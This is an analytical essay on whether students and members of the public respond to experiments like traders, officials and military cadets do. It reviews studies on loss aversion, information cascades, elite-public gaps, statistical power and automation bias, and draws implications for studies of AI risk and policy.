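A person who feels losses 1.4 times as strongly as gains would rather not make a single bet of one unit, because it is worth 2.5/3 - 1.4 × 2/3, or about -0.10, to that person. Three bets judged together are worth about +0.14, because the chance of ending with a loss drops from 67 per cent to 30 per cent. The lottery is the same in both cases, so a person who bets more when the results come in blocks of three is showing the bias.

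| Average bet, out of 100 units | Students | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Result shown after every round | 50.9 | about 45 |
| Result shown after every three rounds | 62.5 | about 75 |
| Treatment effect | 11.6 | about 30 |

Averaged over the two conditions, the students and traders bet similar amounts, about 57 and 60 units. The treatment effect had the same direction in both groups but was about two and a half times as large among the traders, so the student results badly understated it. The traders earned four times as much per unit as the students, to allow for their higher wages, so low stakes are not an obvious explanation for the difference. The trader group included clerks and other exchange employees, but Haigh and List found no significant difference between them and the rest.

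*Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006; journal version 2007) reports an experiment on how people follow one another's choices, with 55 professionals from the same exchange and 54 students. Participants guessed which of two urns the experimenters had picked. In the simpler version, urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held the reverse. Players took turns drawing one ball in private and announcing their guess aloud. If the first two players say A, the third should say A even after drawing a *b*, because that ball cancels only one of the two earlier draws and A is still twice as likely as B. Everyone after that should also ignore their own ball, and this information cascade can lead a whole group to the wrong answer.

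Over 1,647 decisions, the students made the statistically correct choice 81 per cent of the time and the professionals 75 per cent. Their earnings did not differ significantly. When the correct choice was to follow the others against their own draw, 61 per cent of students and 49 per cent of professionals did so, a difference that was also not significant.

The professionals were better at judging whom to follow. Unlike the students, they were more willing to join a cascade when the earlier players had chosen well in previous rounds. In a harder version of the game, where a single *a* ball gave little information about the urn, 12 per cent of the professionals' cascade decisions led to the wrong answer, compared with 25 per cent of the students'. The rate at which professionals joined wrong cascades also fell from 13 per cent in the first three rounds to 2 per cent in the last three, while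 the students' behavior hardly changed.

The researchers also varied whether players earned money for correct guesses or lost money for wrong ones. This changed how well the students chose but had no detectable effect on the professionals. So professionals from the same trading floor reacted more than students to how often they saw results, but less to whether they stood to gain or lose. A general rule that professionals are less biased than students, or more biased, is therefore too simple to use for correcting student data.

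A laboratory that releases a model partly because two competitors have already released similar ones is in a position like the third player's. An experiment with students might show roughly how often people follow others in this situation, but it would probably not show how experienced people decide whom to follow.

Professionals can make collective errors in larger samples too. In *Bubbles and Financial Professionals*, Weitzel, Huber and colleagues (2020) ran 116 experimental markets with 412 finance professionals and 502 students, and found that the professionals' markets were also susceptible to price bubbles when traders had plenty of cash.

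### Fréchette's tally

Fréchette counted 13 papers that gave undergraduates and professionals the same task under standard laboratory procedures to test an economic theory. In nine of them, the professionals responded to the situation much as the students did. Where the groups differed, the professionals were more often further from the theory's prediction than closer to it. Across a wider range of groups, including children and representative samples, he found that treatment effects very rarely differed between groups, while estimates of exact quantities varied much more.

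The tally supports using students to find the direction of an effect. But it counts a study of five construction executives the same as a much larger one, and it mostly records direction. In the experiment on myopic loss aversion, which is not among the 13 studies, students matched professionals on the direction of the effect but not on its size. An official deciding whether a reporting rule for AI companies is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect.

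Fréchette explains the remaining differences much as Dyer and Kagel do. Professionals tend to assume that the laboratory has features of their work that it lacks. In a study by Burns, nine wool buyers and nine students bid for identical lots. Prices fell sharply during each session, and seven of the nine buyers said they had not noticed. In their trade, a lower price usually means poorer wool, so they had learned to ignore such changes. The students, who had no such habit, made much more money.

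Familiar context can also help professionals. Cooper and colleagues had Chinese students and textile managers play a game about production targets, in which a productive firm does better in the long run by hiding how productive it is. Managers in the role of planner did noticeably better when the instructions referred to easy and tough contracts than when they used abstract terms. The wording mattered less for the students. An AI risk study that uses neutral labels such as "option A" to avoid leading its participants may therefore remove the cues that make experts perform differently from other people.

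The relevant professionals are also not always easy to identify. Two teams tested chess players in the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue and, in theory, the first player should stop at once. One team found that grandmasters always did so when they moved first, while the other found that none of theirs did. Fréchette points out that nobody plays this game for a living, and that chess players are above all professionals at chess. Similarly, an engineer who trains language models may have no more practice than a student at judging how a rival government would respond to a treaty.

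### Students, the public and crowdworkers

Most AI risk studies use crowdworkers or panels of the public instead of students. In *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv gave the same survey, with money at stake, to almost all the students at Caltech, a representative sample of Americans and workers on Mechanical Turk. The American sample had 1,000 people, according to a summary by the American Economic Association, and the researchers added a couple of hundred students from the University of British Columbia in case Caltech students were too unusual.

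Average behavior differed across the samples, but the students' averages provided bounds for those of the other groups. For example, if students are the least generous group, their average generosity is a lower bound for the other groups' averages. The correlations between behaviors were largely similar in all the samples. This fits the pattern that relationships transfer better than levels, though a correlation is not a treatment effect, and the survey included no professional sample.

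Non-student participants also gave noisier answers. Noise makes a relationship look weaker than it is. If the true correlation between two attitudes is 0.5 and 80 per cent of the variation in each measure is real, the observed correlation will be 0.4, and if only half is real, it will be 0.25. Two groups in a study of AI attitudes can therefore show different correlations when they differ only in how carefully they answered.

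### When experience produces skill

Professionals often do no better than students in the laboratory, which might mean that their expertise is an illusion. *Financial Forecasting in the Lab and the Field* (Bao, Corgnet and colleagues, 2022) tested this by giving the same people artificial tasks and then a realistic one. The participants were certified Japanese financial analysts and students at Osaka University, one of the country's most selective. Three of the tasks were abstract, such as predicting the next step of a random series or the price of an unnamed stock from its chart. In the fourth, participants forecast the Nikkei share index three to four weeks ahead and had several days to consult any source they liked.

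Analysts and students did not differ significantly on the three abstract tasks combined, and the students did better on one of them. In forecasting the Nikkei, the analysts had an average error of 5.1 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for the students. The evidence for this advantage is moderate (p = 0.08 after correction for the number of tests). Knowledge of finance accounted for more than half of the gap, and the analysts' years of experience did not explain who forecast well. A study with only the abstract tasks would not have detected the analysts' advantage.

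The advantage was also less impressive than it looks, because repeating the latest value of the index would have given an average error of 2.1 per cent, less than half that of the analysts.

James Shanteau's *Competence in Experts* (1992) helps explain how people can know a great deal and still forecast badly. It compared experts who tend to judge well, such as weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, with experts who often do not, such as clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers. Shanteau argued that the difference lay largely in the tasks, because people become good at judging things that are fairly stable, come up repeatedly and give feedback.

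Daniel Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied the quick and often excellent decisions of fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had a long time to learn them, with prompt and clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound. They also noted that one person can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others.

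The Nikkei forecasters had prompt feedback but hardly any regular cues, because stock prices already reflect most public information. The construction executives had both in their own trade but neither in the laboratory. Dyer and colleagues also drew a conclusion relevant to AI. If people learn rules of thumb rather than theory, those rules are likely to fail when conditions are truly new, and mistakes should be most common when a market is just starting.

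### Three judgments about AI risk

These conditions matter most when a researcher wants experts for their accuracy. A researcher who wants to know what laboratory leaders will do still has to study them, even if they forecast badly, because their beliefs drive the decisions.

The easiest judgment to learn is a near-term capability forecast, such as whether any model will pass a given score on a named test within six months. The answer arrives soon and is usually clear, and a forecaster can make dozens of these predictions a year. Forecasters also have useful cues, such as past scores and the computing power that companies are buying. Unlike a pattern in share prices, a trend in test scores does not disappear because people have noticed it. If a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 should happen, with a standard error of under 5, so a forecaster who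 sees only 55 happen has good reason to adjust. The main danger is that a new training method breaks the trend. Researchers have scored the forecasts that experts made about AI in a 2022 tournament, so experts' skill at this can be measured.

Decisions to release a model are much harder to learn from. Suppose that a company makes six major releases a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious incident. After ten years and 60 releases, there is about a 19 per cent chance that it will have seen at most one incident, in which case its leaders could reasonably believe that the risk was 1 or 2 per cent. If the company holds a model back, nobody finds out whether the release would have been harmless, and if it goes ahead, some misuse may never be discovered. Models and their safeguards also change, so lessons from the first year may not apply in the tenth.

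Some parts of the release decision are easier to learn. A safety team can predict how long outside testers will need to get past a new filter and find out within days whether it was right. It can also predict which kinds of misuse will appear in the first month and compare the list with what happens. Someone who has done this for several releases may have skill at these parts that a student lacks. But the feedback would not teach them how to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits of the release or the consequences of falling behind a competitor.

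No one can learn to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from feedback on the event itself. If one person puts the risk over some period at 1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent, a safe outcome is only 1.1 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second (0.99 against 0.90). If the catastrophe happens, the feedback comes too late to be useful. Experts may still have better reasons for their estimates than crowdworkers do, since they know more about how the systems work and fail. Other people can examine those reasons, but there is no track record on the question to support them.

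A possible way around this is to find people who forecast well on questions that resolve quickly and trust them on slower ones. This assumes that skill carries over from one kind of question to another. In the study by Bao and colleagues, it did not seem to carry over even between four kinds of financial forecast. The average correlation between a person's accuracy on different tasks was 0.013, and none of the six correlations differed significantly from zero. However, each person made a limited number of forecasts on each task, and luck plays a large part in financial forecasting, so the study could have missed some real skill.

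## Experiments run on both political elites and the public

Political scientists have given the same experiments to voters and to people in public office, who are closer to the officials who make AI policy than construction executives or futures traders are. Joshua Kertzer pooled these studies in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) and concluded that the two groups react to experiments in much the same way. Researchers who presented AI crisis scenarios to British members of Parliament cite his work as justification, so it matters how much the pooled studies can prove.

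### Kertzer's 162 treatments

According to Guntermann and Lenz (2022) in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Kertzer's meta-analysis included studies that randomly assigned treatments and ran the same experiment on an elite sample and on a sample of the public or a convenience sample. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. He found 26 such studies, with 162 treatments in total.

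Each treatment has two effects, one for each group. For example, if reading about an attack on an embassy raises support for a military strike from 40 to 52 per cent among the public and from 60 to 65 per cent among officials, the effects are 12 and 5 points, and the gap between them is 7. The officials' higher starting level does not affect the gap. Kertzer estimated the gap for every treatment, ignored its sign, and tested whether it was larger than chance would explain.

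The gap was statistically significant for 39 of the 162 treatments, or 24 per cent. But at the usual 5 per cent threshold, 162 tests would produce about eight significant results on average even if no real gap existed. Kertzer therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false alarms among the significant results. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank, from 0.05 × 1/162 for the smallest to 0.05 × 2/162 for the next, and so on. The largest p-value below its threshold, and every smaller p-value, counts as significant.

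After this correction, 19 gaps (11.7 per cent) remained. Kertzer reported that the effects on elites and the public did not differ significantly in the other 88 per cent of cases.

The correction is a standard way to avoid reporting differences that don't exist. But Kertzer's main claim is that differences are rare, and a stricter test favors that claim by making the groups appear more similar. If about eight of the original 39 gaps were false alarms, about 30 were real, and the correction kept only 19.

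### Gaps in attitudes

Kertzer's second analysis compared attitudes, using surveys that had put the same foreign policy questions to 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public in twelve waves from 1975 to 2018. For each wave, he calculated the correlation between the two groups' answers across the questions. It ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for the groups' different demographic make-up, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the gap in attitudes therefore seems to come from demographic differences between leaders and the public.

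*Are the elites worse than you think?*, a Marginal Revolution blog post on the article, concludes that elites argue from their class and demographic biases and that expertise is therefore worth less than it seems. This goes too far. People acquire much of their expertise through education, so adjusting for education also removes some of the effect of knowing more.

A high correlation can also hide a large gap between the groups. If leaders were 15 points more favorable than the public on every question, the correlation would still be 1. This limitation also applies to a further check by Guntermann and Lenz, who compared the groups' answers in the control conditions of Kertzer's experiments. These answers had a correlation of 0.87 without any demographic adjustment, and the experiments covered more than foreign policy. This is good evidence that a question that divides the public one way will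 usually divide officials the same way, but weaker evidence that the two groups would give the same number.

### What the replication found

Guntermann and Lenz registered their plan in advance, then read all 26 studies and removed 23 treatments that they thought did not belong. Twelve of these came from one study of newspaper opinion pieces, which had also measured views on issues that the pieces did not discuss. The original researchers had expected no effect on those issues, so finding none in either group was not evidence that the groups respond alike.

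They then pooled similar treatments from the same study. Averaging several noisy estimates gives a more precise one, which matters when a study has few officials. Pooling reduced the 139 remaining treatments to 90 and raised the share of gaps that stayed significant after the correction for multiple tests from 12 to 23 per cent.

| Treatments included | Number | Significant gaps | Significant after correction |
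|---|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's full set | 162 | 39 (24%) | 19 (12%) |
| Without the 23 exclusions | 139 | 36 (26%) | 16 (12%) |
| Similar treatments pooled | 90 | 32 (36%) | 21 (23%) |
| Pooled, and the public reacted | 28 | 13 (46%) | 12 (43%) |
| Pooled, and the elites reacted | 30 | 19 (63%) | 19 (63%) |

Most pairs of effects still did not differ significantly, and Guntermann and Lenz say that Kertzer's claim holds in this part of the check. They are more concerned by the last two rows, which show that only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public and only 30 had one on the elites. They report these as 28 and 30 of 139, but the counts appear to come from the pooled set of 90, which would make the shares about a third instead of a fifth. With either total, each group showed no detectable response to most treatments.

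Two null effects are weak evidence that two groups are similar. If generals and students read a weather report before choosing a nuclear strategy, neither group's choices will change, and the gap between the effects will be close to zero. The result would be the same for any two groups, and it shows that the treatment was weak or that participants didn't read it. The gap was significant for 7 per cent of the treatments that had no significant effect on either group, compared with 63 per cent of those that affected both.

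One remedy is a manipulation check, a question that tests whether the treatment changed what the experimenter meant to change, such as how dangerous participants think a rival state is. Researchers had reported such a check for only 13 of the treatments. The gap between elites and the public was significant for six of them, but 13 treatments are too few to draw conclusions from.

### Why the 43 and 63 per cent are too high

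Choosing treatments because their effects were significant exaggerates the gaps between elites and the public, for much the same reason that the lowest of four cost estimates is usually too low. The treatments left after discarding the weak ones are therefore a poor basis for concluding that the two groups differ about half the time.

Suppose a treatment raises support by exactly 10 points among both officials and the public, and a researcher tests it on 100 officials and a much larger sample of the public. The standard error of the officials' estimate is 10 points, so that estimate is significant only if it is about 20 or more, which happens in about 17 per cent of such experiments. In those experiments, the officials' estimate averages 25 points, while the public's stays near 10. A researcher who looks only at the significant cases will therefore see an average gap of 15 points where none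 exists. In these cases, the gap will be statistically significant about 16 per cent of the time, instead of the nominal 5 per cent.

This is well below 63 per cent, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the gaps. But selecting treatments that moved elites significantly also favours those that really do affect elites more than the public, so these differences between the two groups are not typical of all treatments. Luck affects the 43 per cent less, because samples of the public tend to be larger and their estimates more stable.

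Elites and the public probably differ by a meaningful amount on between 12 and 63 per cent of treatments. That range is too wide to be helpful, and better statistical analysis of the same 26 studies cannot narrow it much because most of them had too few officials.

### How large a gap 100 officials can reveal

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Suppose a paired experiment has 100 elites and 1,000 members of the public, with half of each group in the treatment condition. The outcome is a yes-or-no answer, and about 50 per cent say yes.

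- The variance of one yes-or-no answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- The elite effect compares two groups of 50, so its variance is 0.25/50 + 0.25/50 = 0.010, and its standard error is 10 points.
- The public effect compares two groups of 500, so its variance is 0.25/500 + 0.25/500 = 0.001, and its standard error is about 3.2 points.
- The variance of the gap is the sum, 0.011, which gives a standard error of 10.5 points.
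- To detect a gap with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent threshold, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 29 points.

Few treatments in survey experiments have a 29-point effect on any group, let alone effects that differ by 29 points between groups. If the treatment raised support by 10 points among the public and 20 among officials, the public sample would understate the effect on officials by half, but this study would detect the difference only 16 per cent of the time.

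Kertzer found 39 significant gaps in 162 comparisons, before correction. If every comparison had samples of this size, and every treatment affected elites and the public differently by 13 points, each comparison would have about a 24 per cent chance of a significant result, and the expected count would also be 39. Kertzer's studies varied in size, and this hypothetical does not establish how much the groups in them really differed. But we cannot tell from the number of significant results alone whether elites and the public rarely differ or always differ by a fair amount.

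Political science studies often have low statistical power. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that it averages 11 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in economics.

Recruiting more members of the public hardly helps, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the elite sample. Even with a million people in the public sample, the smallest detectable gap falls only from 29 points to 28.

### Testing for similarity directly

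Researchers who want to claim that two groups are alike should test that claim, usually with an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they choose the largest gap that would be too small to matter, say 10 points in either direction. They then calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap and check that it lies entirely between -10 and +10, which would rule out larger gaps. A small or noisy study fails this test because its interval is too wide, rather than passing by default.

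With 100 elites and 1,000 members of the public, the interval extends 17 points on each side of the estimate, so even if the estimated effects were identical in the two groups, the study could not show that the true effects were within 10 points of each other. The table gives the approximate number of elites a one-question study needs for 80 per cent power. The equivalence rows assume that the true gap is zero.

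| Aim | Elites needed with 1,000 public participants | Elites needed with an unlimited public sample |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a gap of 20 points | 240 | 200 |
| Show that the gap is under 20 points | 270 | 210 |
| Detect a gap of 10 points | 3,650 | 790 |
| Show that the gap is under 10 points | 6,000 | 860 |

Choosing the margin is the hard part because it depends on how the result will be used. An agency comparing the benefits of a reporting rule with its costs would need a narrower margin than a team that only wants to know whether incident reports make people more cautious.

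There may be fewer than 200 leaders of AI laboratories, so even the easiest of these targets is out of reach for studies of them. Researchers can partly compensate by asking each person to make several choices.

### State Department staff and the public

Scholten and Zhirkov (2025), in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, ran the same conjoint experiment on 985 members of the American public and 147 State Department employees recruited through LinkedIn advertisements. Each participant saw six pairs of imaginary countries and chose the one in each pair against which military action would be more justified. The countries varied at random in the reason for military action, form of government, main religion, trade with the United States, military strength and status as an American ally.

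Because each participant made six choices, the standard errors of the gaps were only about 2.5 points. They would have been nearly 9 points if the same number of people had answered a single yes-or-no question. The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that participants chose a country as the more justified target.

| Feature of the country | Public | State Department staff | Gap |
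|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy instead of autocracy | -3.3 | -15.9 | -12.7 |
| American ally | -5.9 | -21.4 | -15.5 |
| High trade with the United States | -0.6 | -7.6 | -7.0 |
| Strong military | +4.1 | -2.1 | -6.1 |
| Christian instead of Muslim | -0.8 | -0.7 | +0.2 |

Four of the five gaps were significant. Democracy and alliances affected both groups in the same direction, but the staff reacted between three and a half and five times as strongly. Kertzer's method would count these as differences, but a researcher who only wanted to know whether people are reluctant to attack democracies would have got the right answer from the public.

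Careless answers from online participants shrink effects, but they could explain only a small part of the gap between the public and the staff. If the public's true reaction to democracy were as strong as the staff's, about 80 per cent of the public sample would have had to choose at random to produce this gap. They clearly did not, because they responded to alliances and military strength.

The groups matched only on religion. The 90 per cent interval for that gap runs from roughly -4 to +4 points, so it would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5. But neither group reacted to religion. An equivalence test addresses the problem of small samples but not that of weak treatments, so a researcher who wants to show that two groups respond alike also needs a treatment that clearly affected at least one of them.

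Scholten and Zhirkov also examined whether demographics explain the gap, as Kertzer's work on attitudes would suggest. College-educated members of the public were 5.4 points less likely to choose a democracy as the target, compared with 1.4 points for those without a college education. Scholten and Zhirkov regard this as a partial explanation, since all the staff had a college education and fewer than half of the public did. Replacing the whole public sample with college graduates would reduce the gap on democracy only from 12.7 points to about 10.5. Low ethnocentrism (a weaker tendency to favor one's own group) made a similar difference, but most of the gap would probably remain after adjusting for both. Hardly anyone in a public sample has worked in diplomacy, so reweighting the sample cannot show how that work affects judgment.

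The study provides limited evidence about officials in general because it had only 147 staff members, who had chosen to answer an advertisement, and most State Department employees do not decide on military strikes. Participants in elite samples are often stand-ins themselves for the ministers and advisers above them.

### Officers, politicians and earlier gaps

*Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World* (Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz 2006), also in Kertzer's pool, is the best-known study to find a gap. In its counterterrorism exercise, more than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, while over 90 per cent of the officers recommended some kind of action. The officers were also more likely to settle for an option that was good enough, while the students tended to look for the best one.

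The share who would act differed by at least 23 percentage points between officers and students, so a laboratory study that used students to predict how often officials intervene would have been badly wrong. But this difference in levels does not show whether officers and students would respond differently to better intelligence or a higher risk of casualties.

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017), the second much-cited study, used decision tasks to compare treatment effects among serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with those among people who were not politicians. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors of judgment. They held more firmly to whatever policy the question described as the status quo, and their attitude to risk depended strongly on whether a problem was worded as a gain or a loss. When asked to vote on whether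 to extend a small loan programme, they were also more prone to the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to keep funding something because money has already been spent on it.

Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* describes an earlier paper by Loewen's team that found the same pattern. The wording of a problem swayed Canadian members of Parliament in the same direction as 515 Canadian citizens, but more strongly.

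Whether these results show a gap between politicians and the public depends on whether one compares the direction or the size of their errors. *In a League of Their Own*, a chapter comparing politicians with other people, cites Sheffer and colleagues as its main example of similarity and Mintz and colleagues as its main example of difference. This classification is fair for the direction of the errors, but politicians in Sheffer's study made larger errors, the opposite of what one would expect if holding office taught people to decide more rationally.

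This matters for AI policy because sunk costs are common in it. Governments have paid for computing centres, and laboratories have paid for training runs. Suppose a study found that online participants were 10 percentage points more likely to continue a dangerous AI project if they had already spent a lot on it. The politicians' results suggest that the effect might be larger among ministers, and they do not justify assuming that ministers would be unaffected.

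### Paired studies since 2022

More recent comparisons have produced mixed results, and some are less clear than they look. For *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, Peez asked 253 American executive branch staff and 1,004 members of the public between November 2022 and January 2023 whether the United States should increase sanctions on Russia. Some respondents in each group, chosen at random, first read that 80 per cent of the public supported more sanctions.

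Without this information, 68.0 per cent of the staff and 54.8 per cent of the public were in favor. The information raised support by 8.3 points among the staff and by 15.6 among the public. Peez concludes that the public was far more responsive. If his treatment and control groups were equal in size, though, the standard error of the 7.3-point gap is about 6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The gaps also shrank when Peez compared the staff with members of the public who resembled them. The study leaves the main question open, even though its sample of 253 officials is large for this field.

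*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a larger elite sample, run in 2018 on 588 foreign policy leaders and 1,000 American adults. Participants read a scenario in which one country invades another. Half read that NATO supported sending troops to push out the invaders, and half that NATO opposed it. NATO's support made both groups more favorable. The elites were less supportive than the public when NATO was opposed and about equally supportive when it was in favor, so the estimated effect on elites was somewhat larger, but the difference between the two effects was not significant. This is better evidence of similarity than most of the 162 treatments can give, because the treatment clearly moved both groups. Still, if support is a yes-or-no answer, a study of this size could reliably detect a difference between the two effects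 only if it were about 15 points or more.

The same project shows that the public cannot stand in for officials on questions about what the public believes. Between 2004 and 2024, the researchers compared elites' estimates of public opinion with actual public opinion on 24 foreign policy questions. The correlation was only 0.06. Elites consistently thought Americans were more inward-looking than they are. In the NATO experiment, elites misjudged public opinion by more than the public did.

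Officials act on what they believe voters want, so their mistakes about voters can affect policy. Guntermann and Lenz single out a study by Rosenzweig for this reason. In it, members of the public expected voters to punish a candidate who supported political violence, while politicians thought that this might, if anything, help the candidate. Surveying voters therefore cannot show whether ministers would avoid a pause in AI development for fear of the voters, because the ministers may misjudge what voters think.

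Politicians and the public are more alike when their own side stands to gain. *Elitism versus Populism* (Bram, 2025) reports five experiments with about 300 state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public in the United States. In answer to abstract survey questions, the politicians expressed more commitment to the rights of political minorities than the public did, as decades of earlier surveys had found. Three of the experiments then described a specific policy and varied only whether the participant's own party held the majority. Politicians and the public were similarly willing to entrench their party's power, so the abstract questions alone would have exaggerated the difference between the two groups.

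A similar contrast could appear in AI. When asked whether safety should come before speed, laboratory leaders may well agree more often than the public does. Finding out how far that agreement holds when their own company is behind would require an experiment that varies which company is ahead.

All of these experiments are limited because elected officials do not make decisions alone. In Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, Sheffer and Loewen find politicians' sunk-cost errors surprising because politicians have expert advisers and regularly review programmes. An experiment that tests politicians individually leaves out most of that support. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) reports that American legislators seem to base their votes on accurate beliefs about policy by the time a bill reaches them, but because of the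 legislature's procedures. Beforehand, they had no more expertise than the general public, and they were no better at learning. A legislator who answers a questionnaire about an AI bill in its first week may therefore know as little as a voter, but still cast a well-informed vote six months later.

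## Military cadets and the public taking advice from an AI system

The politicians in those experiments decided without the advisers who support them at work. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave participants an adviser and told some of them that it was an AI system. They studied how often people follow an AI system's wrong advice (automation bias) and reject its correct advice (algorithm aversion). They compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public. The cadets followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may be the reason, but the evidence that training caused the gap is much weaker than the evidence that the gap exists.

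### The aircraft task

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. A guide showed them three features to check: the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten real rounds followed, five easier and five harder, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

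After each first answer, participants usually received advice. The researchers varied three things at random:

- whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through both;
- whether its advice was right or wrong.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions, and in each, participants could keep or change their answer. In a ninth condition, participants read that the team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. No real analyst or AI system took part. Because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, an adviser with "extensive testing" was right about half the time, as was one without it.

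The cadets took part in May 2025 through a compulsory course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 of them, and 236 completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course. The public sample came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with the same experiment (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). To match the cadets, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The average age was 22 in the public sample and just under 23 among the cadets, but 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample.

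The groups differed before anyone received advice. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing.

### How the researchers scored the errors

Kahn and colleagues measured the two errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the guide, and only for advice from the AI. They counted changing an answer to follow wrong advice as automation bias, and failing to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion.

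| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Automation bias | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the participant could not have made the error in question, such as following wrong advice when the advice was right. The researchers therefore also ran a regression on only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for practice score, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex. In this analysis, the public followed wrong advice 18.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 15.0 to 21.3) and the cadets 8.3 per cent (4.4 to 12.1). These are better estimates of how often each group follows the system's advice when it is wrong.

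The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. The advice must have been correct in about half of the public's 1,592 rounds, or roughly 796, and the 718 cases counted as aversion are 90 per cent of those. If all 718 were people keeping a wrong answer, the public would have started out wrong in at least 90 per cent of these rounds, which is far worse than guessing. The count must therefore include people who identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed, which is not algorithm aversion.

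Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice and that, contrary to their hypothesis, the cadets were no less averse to the system's advice than the public. Neither conclusion is reliable, and not only because, as they acknowledge, their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

A rough correction is to subtract the 718 cases from 796, which leaves about 78 rounds in which members of the public changed a wrong answer to follow correct advice. The same subtraction leaves about 29 for the cadets. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, the public started out wrong in about 382 of the rounds with correct advice and the cadets in about 59. The cadets would then have accepted about half of the corrections they received and the public about a fifth. The cadets'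 figure is fragile and would fall to a third if just ten fewer of their rounds had correct advice. Still, the cadets may have been better than the public at using good advice as well as at resisting bad advice, and the published figures would not show this.

### Two sets of switching rates

The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often participants changed their answers, which differ by a factor of about two. In its tables of summary statistics, the public changed their answers in 23 per cent of their 6,254 rounds with advice, and the cadets in 14 per cent of their 2,072. These rates count any change, whether the advice came from the AI or the analyst, and whether it was right or wrong.

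The main text gives rates of 11.6 per cent for the public and 6.5 per cent for the cadets, without stating what they are shares of. They may count only changes towards wrong advice, which would give rates of about this size. In both the tables and the text, the cadets changed their answers about 60 per cent as often as the public, so the comparison between the groups holds as long as both figures come from the same place.

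The paper breaks down only the lower rates by type of adviser.

| Adviser | Public changed answer | Cadets changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| AI algorithm | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |

The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public. The effect was significant only among the cadets, which does not by itself prove that the two effects differ. But if these rates cover all the rounds with advice, and the rounds are treated as independent, the gap between the effects is 3.6 points with a standard error of about 1.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

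Telling the cadets how thoroughly a developer had tested its system clearly affected whether they relied on it, but a researcher who used only these 702 members of the public as stand-ins would have concluded that this information made no difference.

Neither group responded significantly differently to an AI adviser than to a human one. What the study calls automation bias therefore looks more like a general willingness to take advice than special deference to machines.

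### Does training explain the gap?

Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot definitively prove that training made the cadets better users of AI, and that the causal mechanism is beyond the scope of the paper. But their conclusion recommends training as a way to reduce automation bias, and Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), omits the caution altogether. The study compared two groups that differed in many ways besides the cadets' training, and the researchers did not train anyone.

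The most obvious rival explanation is skill at the task. When a person and an adviser disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly, the person should go with whoever is more likely to be right. Someone who is right 52 per cent of the time should therefore follow any adviser that seems better than chance, while someone who is right 77 per cent of the time should follow only an adviser that seems better than that, and has good reason to ask how well tested it is. The public and the cadets behaved roughly this way, which would not have required any teaching about AI.

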